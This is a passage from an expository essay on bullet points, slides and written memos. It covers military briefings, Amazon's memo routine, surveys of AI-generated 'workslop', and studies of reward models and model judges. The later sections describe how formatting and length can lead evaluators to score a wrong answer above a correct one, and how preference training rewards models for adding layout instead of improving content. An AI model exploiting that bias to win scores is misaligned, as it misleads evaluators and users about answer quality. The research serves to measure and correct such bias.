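But unlike the Boeing slide, this one made its bad news easy to grasp. It described violence as "at all-time high, spreading geographically", and the *Times* headline reported a sharp movement towards chaos. However, it lacked the evidence a reader would need to judge how bad things were, or why. Tufte concedes that other slides in the set may have done better, and that nobody can collect good data in the middle of such a war.

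Officers were also distorting awkward facts before PowerPoint existed. Victor Yodaiken, another contributor, recalled a story from Neil Sheehan's biography of John Paul Vann, an American adviser in Vietnam. Vann sent in a map of his district that showed areas on the American side in white, enemy areas in red and disputed areas in pink. His headquarters returned it because too few areas were white.

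### What slides do well

The Small Wars Journal essay gives the best practical defence of slides. Planners of an air assault, which may involve dozens of aircraft, artillery and hundreds of troops, can email each other maps and satellite pictures on slides. Despite his complaints, Shekleton could sketch a simple mission on a satellite image, brief his company's leaders and hand out the file within minutes. Hammes accepts slides for urgent operations of this kind, when most people present already know the background.

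However, people could forward slides without knowing what they meant. An officer who signed himself Schmedlap said colleagues sent him slides instead of an explanation. When he called to ask what he was meant to learn from them, the sender almost never knew, because the file had been passed along a long chain of people.

Plain slides can also carry an argument. In 2006 Captain Travis Patriquin made 18 slides, with stick figures and the language of a children's book, to argue that the Americans should work with local sheikhs in Anbar province. The essay claims that his ideas helped change the course of the war, but it offers little evidence for such a large effect. Senior officers did pass the slides around, though, and Patriquin's style suited his argument because a story shows how one event leads to another. In February 2026, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Operation Desert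 Storm and lessons from the Mother of All Briefings* recommended an older model, General Norman Schwarzkopf's 1991 briefing on the Gulf War. Schwarzkopf used charts and maps to explain an operation to the public, so he didn't need to help anyone choose one.

### Bans, apps and writing lessons

Commanders have tried to restrict slides for decades. By 2000, according to StrategyPage, many articles and orders had failed to stop their spread. In February 2015 Ash Carter, the new defense secretary, told senior commanders not to use slides at a meeting in Kuwait. Defense One's *Can Ash Carter change DOD's PowerPoint culture?* (2015) doubted that his example would change much elsewhere. From the Green Notebook's *Leaders Must (Unfortunately) Wield PowerPoint. These Tips Can Help* (2024) still treated slides as unavoidable. None of these accounts measures whether decisions improved where commanders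 restricted slides.

Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, tried a written alternative in the 2000s. Its staff posted news as text on a secure website, where a mark beside each entry showed whether the reader had seen the latest version. A general could read the entries without waiting for someone to simplify them. Steve Roach, who worked on the system, said it saved a great deal of time "in theory".

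More recent efforts favour data over prose. A column in Army Communicator for April 2025 said that the Army's network "isn't about emailing large PowerPoint briefs" but about carrying data to those who fight. A writer for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, complains that planning slides go out of date at once, and wants staffs to use databases sortable by unit or date. In 2026 the Marine Corps ordered its units to use a new app for situation reports, according to DefenseScoop. Such systems could supply the numbers that Tufte found missing from the Iraq slide, but somebody would still have to write down why attacks are rising.

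General Randy George, as Army Chief of Staff, also urged the Army's leaders to publish their ideas, and in *Train as You Write*, Feinberg (2026) called for more writing in everyday training. These efforts may produce officers who can write a clear two-page paper, but their commanders would still have to set aside time to read it.

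## Do written memos lead to better decisions than slides?

Since 2004, senior managers at Amazon have started meetings by silently reading a memo, now limited to six pages. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has called the ban on slides "probably the smartest thing we ever did", according to Right Attitudes (2021), a management blog. He may be right, but Amazon changed several things at once, and most of them have little to do with bullet points.

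### From slides to six pages

In 2004, Bezos and the executives who reported to him, known as the S-team, met for four hours every week, and two or three other teams would come in to report on their business or ask for a decision. Colin Bryar, then Bezos's technical adviser, recalls in *Amazon Narratives* (Bryar, Carr and Chokshi, 2021) that some meetings ran over and that they never achieved what he and his colleagues wanted. *Amazon Narratives* is an interview that he and Bill Carr, another former Amazon vice president, gave Sonal Chokshi when their book *Working Backwards* was published. Bezos decided to give up slides after one particularly painful meeting. Bryar and his colleagues admired Edward Tufte, who had spoken at Amazon. Tufte takes credit for the decision in a post on his website, *Edward Tufte presentation method caused Jeff Bezos, Amazon, AWS to throw out PowerPoint* (2022),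 and Bryar's account partly supports his claim.

On 9 June 2004, Jeff Bezos emailed the S-team under the subject line "No powerpoint presentations from now on at steam". Business Insider's *A 2004 email from Jeff Bezos explains why Powerpoint presentations aren't allowed* reprints the message. Bezos asked for structured narrative text and objected to bullet points as well as the software, warning that a list of them typed in Word "would be just as bad as powerpoint". He explained that a four-page memo is harder to write than twenty slides because writing the narrative "forces better thought and better understanding of what's more important than what". He thought slides let people gloss over ideas and ignore how they are connected.

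Bryar and Carr admit in their book that Amazon's first memos were "laughably poor" by later standards, and some teams ignored the length limit. Amazon began with four pages and found that six suited an hour's meeting. *The Power of Amazon's Written Narratives* describes the format as single-spaced pages in 11-point type, plus any appendices, which nobody has to read.

For about the first 20 minutes, everyone reads the memo and notes down questions, often as comments in a shared document, where the presenting team can answer the simple ones immediately. After the reading, newcomers tend to offer to walk the group through the memo, and Bryar says you should stop them right away. The group spends the other 40 minutes discussing the memo, either page by page or with each person commenting in turn, and then approves the proposal or debates it further. Carr recommends ending the memo with a list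 of the decisions the meeting has to make, so Amazon still uses lists when the items can stand alone.

### What the routine changes besides the format

Only the use of full sentences in this routine is relevant to the case against bullets. A writer who has to explain why a product will sell must commit to a reason, and Bryar thinks a narrative is much better than PowerPoint's hierarchy for arguments with several causes.

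Amazon's managers also benefit from having the same complete text in front of them. Anecdote (2018) quotes Bezos complaining that executives interrupt slide presentations, whereas a reader with a question on page 2 of a memo may find the answer on page 4. Carr adds that a recent graduate's written comments are as visible as a senior executive's, and that people who miss the meeting can read the memo later. Bryar believes that memos also stop a charismatic speaker from persuading the company to adopt a bad idea. But a report written entirely in bullets would have most of these advantages if everyone received the same copy.

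A company could also set aside 20 minutes of silent reading for slides just as easily as Amazon does for memos. The system that Hammes remembered worked only if officers did the reading beforehand, whereas Amazon gives people time to read during the meeting.

The work that goes into a memo before the meeting may also matter. In his Amazon shareholder letter for 2017, Bezos wrote that a great memo probably takes a week or more. The writers redraft it, ask colleagues to improve it, set it aside for a couple of days and then edit it again "with a fresh mind". Slides would presumably improve too if their authors spent a week on them and took colleagues' criticism.

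Bryar and Carr make large claims about how much information a memo holds. Bryar says it conveys about ten times as much as slides, while *The Power of Amazon's Written Narratives* puts the difference at seven to nine times as many words per page. By the second measure, a four-page memo contains as many words as 28 to 36 slides. Bezos compared a four-page memo with twenty slides, so his memo would contain less than twice as many words, even before counting what the presenter says aloud.

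The claim that people read about three times as fast as a presenter talks has a similar problem. Six pages in that format might hold 3,300 words. Someone who takes 20 minutes to read them is reading at 165 words a minute, which isn't much faster than ordinary speech. But Amazon's managers also use that time to reread passages and write comments, which may be worth more than the speed. Carr repeats a former colleague's remark that Amazon's executives are seven or eight times better informed than those elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the number is so close to the one for words per page that it may have come from there.

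To test whether the prose itself matters, a company could have its teams write proposals as either narratives or bulleted documents, with the format chosen at random. Every team would get the same preparation time, and every meeting would start with the same silent reading. Outsiders could then judge the reasoning behind each decision, or managers could check a year later how many decisions they had reversed. Bryar and Carr don't describe a test like this in the interview, or even a simpler before-and-after comparison, such as the share of meetings that ended in a decision in 2003 and in 2005. Moulton and colleagues assigned formats at random in their experiments, but they compared slides with speech and didn't include a memo.

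### Why Amazon's success doesn't settle it

Carr credits Amazon's use of narratives instead of PowerPoint in meetings as one of the main reasons it runs such different businesses well. But Amazon also had other unusual habits, such as drafting a product's press release before building it, and we can't tell from its growth which of them mattered. At the start of the interview, Chokshi raised a related worry that people who tell such stories with hindsight leave out the failures. Bezos mentions "billions of dollars' worth of failures" in the same letter that praises the memos. Unless all of those failures date from before Amazon adopted memos in 2004, some of them must have had convincing memos.

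Bryar and Carr worked at Amazon for a combined 27 years, so they know the practice well, but they also had a book to promote and are hardly neutral. *'Working Backwards' by Colin Bryar and Bill Carr* (2023), a review of the book, praises its account of Amazon's principles but advises readers to skip the second half because it has too much of a "marketing message".

An earlier case shows how little we can learn from a company's success. Louis Gerstner took over IBM on 1 April 1993, when it faced bankruptcy or a break-up, according to his obituary in Fortune (2025). IBM's managers always used "foils", their name for projected transparencies, in presentations. According to eWeek, Nicholas Donofrio, who ran the System/390 business, was in the middle of a foil at one of Gerstner's first briefings when Gerstner switched off the projector and said, "Let's just talk about your business."

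IBM recovered after Gerstner replaced slides with conversation rather than memos, so its recovery is as good evidence for talking as Amazon's growth is for silent reading. Gerstner also stopped the plan to break IBM up, cut costs, dismissed 35,000 people and moved the company towards business services, any of which probably mattered more than dropping slides. Dropping them may still have been useful, since a manager who has to talk without slides soon shows how well they know the business.

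Bryar and Carr have since taken the narrative memo to other companies. Carr says that the typical author there will "vomit out about 25 pages" of raw data, and that getting them to shape it into six pages of argument is really hard. Being free to write in prose didn't make these authors decide what mattered most. Bezos's claim that narrative forces better thought therefore seems to hold only if somebody enforces the page limit and rejects bad drafts. Carr doesn't report whether those companies made better decisions afterward.

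### Time, talent and smooth prose

Memos take a lot of time. If one person spends a week writing a memo and 15 people read it for 20 minutes each, that is about 40 hours of writing and five of reading before any discussion. Carr, who is otherwise almost entirely positive about the system, says that reading detailed narratives for ten hours a day is mentally exhausting. Slides take time too, and a presentation that lacks detail may lead to a second meeting, but a week's work makes sense only for a fairly important decision. Hammes would count this limit as an advantage, since he thinks commanders already make too many decisions.

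Chokshi worried that memos would reward the best writers, as slides reward the best presenters. Bryar answered that "the best thinkers" write the best narratives, and that some of the best he has read came from people whose first language wasn't English. Carr said that software engineers wrote many of the best ones. These answers are only partly reassuring, because readers at Amazon see a person's thinking mainly through the memo. A good thinker who writes badly would look like a poor thinker, so Bryar might never notice the exceptions to his rule.

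Bezos says in the shareholder letter that a memo is a team's work, and that someone on the team needs to write well, but it needn't be the person whose idea it is. Amazon also traditionally leaves authors' names off its memos. This should help a poor writer with capable colleagues, although people at the meeting still know which team wrote the memo.

The objection about smooth prose is harder to answer. Charismatic speakers lose some of their power when memos replace slides, but charismatic writers may gain it, because they can make a false inference sound convincing. Bezos grants that the quality of Amazon's memos "varies widely", and says readers recognise a great one when they see it. Readers may well agree about which memos are great, but they can all find an argument well written and be wrong about whether it is sound. During Columbia's last flight, Rodney Rocha wrote to his managers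 in careful full sentences but still left out the size of Crater's test pieces.

The silent reading and long discussion offer some protection against a weak argument. Fifteen people with time to read may find a gap that one hurried reader would miss, and they can question the authors about it immediately. So the meeting may be a better safeguard than the prose, at least when the authors have to explain what they wrote.

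### When a language model writes the memo

Bezos's case for the memo depended on its being hard to write. In 2004, he could assume that anyone who handed in four pages of connected prose had written them, or that a colleague had. A language model can now produce six pages in about a minute, with words like "because" and "although" wherever a reader expects them.

Suppose a planner gives a language model the three goals from the five-year plan (more market share, higher profits, ten new products a year) and asks for a narrative. The model might write the marketing story, in which advertising brings in customers and idle factory capacity keeps costs low. The executives would then all be reading the same story instead of each assuming a different one. But the model has supplied the connections that the bullets left out, and they may be wrong. The planner may not have considered the product story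 at all, and nobody has checked whether the factories have any idle capacity.

Before language models, a coherent memo was at least modest evidence that someone had thought the matter through. It's much weaker evidence now, and a reader can't tell whether a planner accepted a model's first draft in ten minutes or spent a week disputing every sentence of it. In the second case, Bezos's argument mostly holds. Amazon's routine still provides some check, because a team that can't defend its memo may face an uncomfortable 40-minute discussion. A company that circulates memos without meeting to discuss them doesn't have that check.

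Models could also make the system fairer. An engineer who reasons well but writes awkward English can use one to fix the sentences without changing the argument. One newsletter, *Open every decision meeting with twenty minutes of silence*, recommends writing the memo yourself, then asking a model to find unstated assumptions and list the questions a sceptical finance chief would ask. The writer still does the hard part, but this is one person's advice, and the newsletter doesn't report testing it.

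In October 2025, the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reported that half the employees in a survey said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. It also reported that 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used AI. If employees write memos this way, they lose the criticism from colleagues that Bezos considers essential, and their readers don't know it is missing. The article advises employees not to use any output they can't explain or defend.

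### The workslop survey

The word "workslop" in that title comes from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, a *Harvard Business Review* article of September 2025. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) define it as AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but doesn't meaningfully advance the task. They include well-formatted slides and long, structured reports among the polished work that people can quickly produce with AI. Fortune (2025) gave an example more familiar to office workers, a memo full of stuffy words like "underscore" and "commendable".

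The researchers came from BetterUp, which sells coaching for employees and managers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. In August and September 2025, they surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees who described themselves as desk workers, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the survey question, which described workslop without using the word. It asked about "work content that you believe is AI-generated" which looks as if it completes a task but is useless or poor, or gives the impression that the sender "didn't put in enough effort". This could be a document, a slide deck, an email or code, and it might be "overly long, hard to read, fancy" or sound different from normal. Respondents estimated how much of the work they had received from colleagues in the last month fitted this description.

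In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, 40% of respondents had received workslop. They estimated spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. Using this estimate and their salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The total is correct only if the $186 applies to the 41% of workers counted as affected (10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 is about $9.15 million). The paper calls the $186 a cost "per employee", but spread over the whole staff it would be about $76 a month.

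Collins mainly objects that the survey doesn't compare bad AI work with anything. He says he has spent plenty of time fixing bad work by humans, and that people who send slop made with AI would probably have sent slop anyway. The survey also didn't ask about good AI work, so it can't show whether AI wastes more time than it saves. BetterUp's own page supports his objection, because it puts the time per instance at 1 hour and 51 minutes, "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves". If only those 20 minutes are extra, the true cost is less than a fifth of the advertised one.

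Estimates of how many people send workslop differ widely. Axios reported that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted to sending it. A follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), put the figure at 53%. That figure includes anyone who said at least some of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, so the lower one may reflect a stricter standard, though neither article explains the difference. *Workslop*, a research preprint based on 962 American desk workers, gives nearly the same results as the follow-up, with 52.7% sending some and 38% receiving it. Recipients lost about 3.4 hours a month to it.

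BetterUp has an interest in these numbers. Its page on the hidden cost leads into an advertisement for its platform, and its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, co-wrote the follow-up article. The survey may still be right, but this interest is a reason to rely more on the finding that many office workers think they get bad AI-generated work than on the $9 million figure.

The survey has a more basic limitation as evidence in the dispute over bullets. Respondents could report only the bad work they had noticed, and about half of them thought less of the sender's ability because of it. The survey therefore doesn't measure how often bad work passes for good, which is what critics of bullets fear most. It also doesn't separate bulleted documents from prose, and some of what respondents took for AI writing may have been written by a colleague with a stuffy style.

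It is more informative about how companies have managed the tools. In the follow-up, 41% of employees said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions, and one company president described the policy as "use it everywhere every day". Niederhoffer and her co-authors write that people sent work they knew was poor mainly because they felt overstretched. The preprint also found that workslop was more common among people whose organisations encouraged AI use and who had little control over how they used it. These are correlations, but they fit the older suspicion that pressure at work produces bad documents whatever the tool. The follow-up recommends clear rules about when to use AI, and reviews that don't leave the judgment to AI.

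The problem continued into 2026. BetterUp and the Stanford lab extended their survey to Canada and Britain between September 2025 and March 2026, and 44% of the Canadian desk workers said they had received workslop from a colleague. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* described the further worry that errors in such documents build up as they pass between teams and make the organisation's shared knowledge less reliable. Hammes valued written papers partly because they recorded why a commander had made a decision. If a model makes up the reasons in a memo and nobody checks them, the next team to read it will mistake them for the actual reasons behind the decision.

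## Do reward models and model judges mistake layout for quality?

Language models learn how to lay out their answers partly from comparisons that raters make during training. Since 2024, researchers have measured how strongly reward models and model judges favour formatted text. Some compare the same answer with and without formatting, while others compare a wrong answer in an elaborate layout with a correct one in plain text. They often call a preference for the formatted answer "style bias" in both cases, although it is clearly a mistake only when that answer is wrong.

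### How a correct answer can lose

Most reward models predict a rater's choice from the gap between two answers' scores, using the formula from the first section. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives a correct answer 1.0 and a wrong one 0.6, both in plain prose. The gap is 0.4, so the formula predicts that raters will pick the correct answer about 60% of the time. If the wrong answer is then given headings and bold key phrases, and the reward model adds 0.8 for the layout, its score rises to 1.4. The gap becomes −0.4, and the predicted rate for the correct answer falls to about 40%. If both answers had the same layout, the 0.8 would cancel out and the rate would return to about 60%.

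The 40% is a prediction about raters. A developer who uses the scores to choose between the two answers will pick the wrong one every time, because it scores 1.4 and the other scores 1.0.

A reward model would learn a bonus of 0.8 if raters saw the same answer in both layouts and chose the formatted version 69% of the time. Real raters may come close to this rate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers have used to train several leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That corresponds to a bonus of about 0.64, which would still let the wrong answer win in the example. But these answers also differed in content, and annotators may have chosen the answers with lists because those answers contained more information.

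### The same answer with and without its marks

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, kept the content fixed. They took questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, and had seven small models answer them. They then picked out answers that contained bold type, a list or some other pattern, and removed that pattern to make a second version, which gave 200 pairs for each pattern. An evaluator that ignored layout should favour the formatted version about 50% of the time, with ties counting as half a win.

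| Evaluator | Bold version won | List version won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic acted as model judges, and the others were reward models that scored answers. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove different biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold but strengthened its preference for lists. Zephyr had no preference for lists and tended to score bold text lower, so a reward model needn't favour either. Zhang and colleagues attribute Zephyr's results to its training data, in which GPT-4 graded answers separately for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

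The results for bold are easier to interpret than those for lists, because removing bold type leaves every word in place. A text written as a list may read worse without its bullets than one written as prose from the start, so some of the preference for lists may have been deserved.

Zhang and colleagues took human preferences from 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes rather than showing people these pairs. The winning answers contained more bold type and more lists than the losing ones, but they were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. People may have voted for the fuller answer, so the votes are weak evidence that layout swayed them. GPT-4's preference for these features was generally stronger than the voters'.

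In one example, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rank answers to the question of how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 ranked the slightly more rigorous one higher. When they put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 ranked that one first. The bold type outweighed a small difference in rigour, but the example doesn't test whether it would outweigh a wrong answer.

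### From a few biased examples to a habit

Zhang's team also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. A reward model trained on a set of comparisons without lists favoured the list version in 51% of test pairs. The team then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding pairs equal to 0.7% of the original data raised the figure to 77.5%, and adding only 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. The set had 71,600 comparisons before the team removed the formatted answers, so 0.14% is at most about a hundred pairs.

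This is partly because the researchers removed every other list from the data, so nothing contradicted the pairs they added. In ordinary data, where people sometimes reject an answer with a list, a hundred such pairs would presumably have much less effect. A preference for bold was also harder to teach. Adding 0.14% raised it only from 57.5% to 61%, though adding 0.7% raised it to 88%.

They then used the reward models to train versions of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta. In the simplest method, the language model wrote five answers to each question, the reward model ranked them, and training made answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. They used four reward models, one trained without biased data and three trained with different amounts of it. All four language models used bold type and lists more often than the original, including the one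 whose reward model was trained without any formatted answers. That reward model had only a slight preference for bold and almost none for lists.

Formatting increased when the language model kept writing new answers and the reward model kept scoring them. One round of this training with 20,000 questions produced about as much formatting as the simpler method did with 60,000. A second common training method that also scores new answers had a similar effect.

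Zhang and colleagues explain that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content. In the invented example, the wrong answer could gain 0.8 from a few asterisks and hash signs. To gain 0.4 for being correct, the language model would have to produce the right answer. If training rewards both, the model will probably learn to add formatting first, and it can do that on any question.

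This is good evidence that preference training can produce heavily formatted answers, but it doesn't show how much of a commercial assistant's formatting comes from that training. The researchers lacked the resources to run larger models, and they had deliberately introduced some of the bias. They also noticed that a version of Llama 3 without preference training used bold and lists much less than Meta's finished version. But a different team had trained that version on its own examples, so preference training may not explain the whole difference.

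### Wrong answers in the better layout

None of this tells us whether layout can make up for a mistake. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a test for that. For each question they obtained a correct and an incorrect answer, both usually from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so that a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the better writer. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, computer code and safety. (In the safety questions, "correct" means helping with a harmless request or refusing a dangerous one.)

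Each answer comes in three styles: a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version in Markdown. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The styles match in three of these, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect answer has it in the other three. The table shows how often three of the nearly 40 reward models gave the correct answer the higher score.

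| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the best overall average, 70.1%. It picked the correct answer about three times in four when both answers had the same style, but slightly less than half the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On these hardest comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. So a more elaborate style could outweigh a difference in correctness that the reward model would often have detected if the styles had matched.

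The 46.6% is Skywork's score alone, although Liu and colleagues present it in their summary as typical of the best reward models. Seven of the twenty models with the highest averages scored above 50% on the hardest comparisons. SOLAR did better when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, so it apparently had the opposite bias, towards plain or short answers. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 0% in the last column, not 50%, so Skywork was still responding to correctness to some extent.

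The benchmark also mixes layout with length. In two of the three hardest comparisons, the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed. The third compares plain text with Markdown, supposedly at the same level of detail. Yet the correct Markdown answers to the safety questions averaged 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), while their plain versions averaged 172. GPT-4o made the plain versions from the Markdown ones and evidently cut some of the content, despite instructions not to change it. The results are good evidence that length and layout together can outweigh correctness, but they don't show the effect of Markdown alone.

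An example from Liu and colleagues shows why the wrong answer wins so easily. One answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, illustrates quantum superposition. Another wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which gives the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. A third answer repeats the mistake and adds a vague remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, so the correct answer has only about a 45% chance of being preferred over it.

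The extra clause added only 0.19 to the score, far less than the 0.8 in the invented example. It was enough because the reward model barely penalized the error. A modest preference for length or layout does little harm when one answer is obviously wrong, but it can decide which answer scores higher when the mistake is a single technical word. Detecting errors better would therefore help as much as weakening the preference for layout.

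### What model judges penalise

A developer can give a model judge written instructions to value accuracy. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether such instructions are enough. They used a popular benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

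They repeated this with four judges. On average, the correlation between the style score and the overall score was 0.999, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also give it a high mark for style.

In their other, more direct experiment, they altered the top-scoring model's answers and had a judge score them again. Changing one important fact in every answer reduced the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible reduced it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%.

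The style changes in these tests were mostly to tone, and none specifically targeted headings or bullets. Some alterations were also easier to notice than others, since sarcasm runs through a whole answer while a false statement may take up one sentence. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, which may have missed many of the errors. If it missed an error, it wasn't ranking style above truth. But a developer who relied on its scores would still conclude that a polite, complete answer with a serious mistake was nearly as good as one without.

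Some later judges also favour formatted text when the content is the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and could declare a tie. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, which would mean choosing Markdown 88% of the time if it never declared a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.72, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68, and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.40. GPT-4o was almost neutral, at 0.10.

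An ideal test would ask the judge about something that layout can't affect. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* comes close.

In this 2026 paper, the judge is shown the same true answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet in front of it, and is asked which is more faithful to the facts. A bullet can't make a statement more faithful, so any consistent preference is a mistake. But the researchers warn that the result depends on the answer's length. They also showed the two versions in a fixed order, so a bias toward the first or second answer could look like a bias for or against bullets.

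### When a preference for layout is fair

Layout can make an answer better. Bold type can help a reader find the dose of a medicine sooner, so a rater who prefers the bolded version to an otherwise identical one has made no mistake. By this argument, a preference for layout is an error only when it outweighs correctness. In the invented example, a layout bonus of 0.3 would have raised the wrong answer's score to 0.9, still below the correct answer's.

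Bharadwaj and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had a language model rewrite an answer to each as a list. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had the model turn the list back into an unstructured answer and compared the two rewritten versions. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. But three people also judged each pair, and the reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time. For answers full of jargon or vague claims, which the reward models also tended to favour, they disagreed with people more than half the time. Of the five features in the study, the reward models agreed with people most on list structure.

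The sample pair in their paper suggests why people liked the lists. One version describes the benefits of exercise for the heart, the bones and mood in a sentence, and the other puts them in a numbered list. The three benefits are separate, so listing them loses nothing. An argument in which one point qualifies another would have been a harder test. Participants were also told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, which may have led some to reward formatting they would otherwise have ignored.

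Soumik concludes instead that the judges are biased and that the Markdown versions aren't really easier to read, citing human choices as confirmation. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two people are too few to support so strong a conclusion, and with only 30 pairs, a result of 57% is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 40% and 75%. If the true figure were 75%, the judges near 97% would still choose Markdown more often than people do, but those near 73% would not.

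*What Wins a Vote?* draws on far more human judgments, analysing 137,113 votes from the French voting site on answers from 116 models. Answers with more headings, lists and bold type won more often, but these features tended to appear together and in longer answers. When the researchers controlled for length, vocabulary and which model wrote each answer, lists no longer made a clear difference, but bold type still did. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. That is a much weaker preference than most of the model judges showed, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison.

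In the same analysis, bold text raised the odds by about 16% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3% when they had asked at least one more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have read more. Another possible explanation is that people who continue a conversation are different kinds of users or ask different kinds of questions.

*What Wins a Vote?* reports that removing the influence of formatting from the votes did not bring the site's ranking of models closer to their results on tests with right answers, as it should have if layout were merely a distraction. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of test performance was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it. Its correlations with the six narrower tests also fell slightly, although none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. Better models may format their answers more, in which case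 the adjustment removes some information about quality along with any bias.

### Attempts to remove the preference

Zhang and colleagues reduced a reward model's preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% by training it to score quality and layout separately, with little or no loss on a standard test of reward models. They also tried deleting formatted answers from the training data, but this removed 57% of their comparisons and produced a worse reward model.

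Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the structured answer was marked as worse. This method made reward models agree with people more often about jargon and vagueness, but their disagreement with people about list structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training had removed a preference that people shared. The study recorded only which answer people liked, so it can't show whether they were right to prefer lists or whether removing that preference improved the reward models.

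Developers can change the instructions they give model judges. Soumik found that asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, so most of the preference remained. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a warning for judges of mathematical answers: "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong." This warning targets the right problem because the judge can still prefer the clearer of two correct answers.

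Other recent methods are less discriminating. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold type by counting the pairs of asterisks in an answer, and treats a reward model's preference for bold as a bias to correct. But a count can't distinguish a bold warning about a dangerous dose from bold scattered over every line. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a more careful test, built from Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the one they chose and had at least as much Markdown. If a reward model favours the longer answer in these cases, its choice contradicts the person's vote. The answer that person chose may still be factually wrong, because voters pick the answer they prefer and nobody checks whether it is correct.

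## Do people miss more errors in heavily formatted answers?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote for answers with more bold type and lists, but their votes don't show whether they missed errors in those answers. To test this directly, researchers could put the same error in differently formatted versions of one answer and count how many readers find it in each. Each participant should see only one version, chosen at random, and should also judge correct answers in the same layout, because someone who calls every answer wrong will catch every error.

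A normal paragraph differs from a list of clipped phrases in both its layout and its connectives, so comparing the two can't show which difference makes readers miss errors. Four versions would separate the effects: a paragraph with its connectives, the same sentences as bullets, the paragraph without its connectives, and those stripped sentences as bullets. If readers missed as many errors in the stripped paragraph as in the stripped list, the bullets themselves would not be causing the misses.

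Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people miss more errors in answers with headings, bullets and bold type. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, 31 graduate students worked with a chatbot whose answers were sometimes deliberately unstructured, but the researchers were studying inconsistency rather than missed errors. Two other experiments come closer, and several more show how tone, length or setting affects what people believe, but all of this is indirect evidence about bullet points.

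### Missing an error or letting it pass

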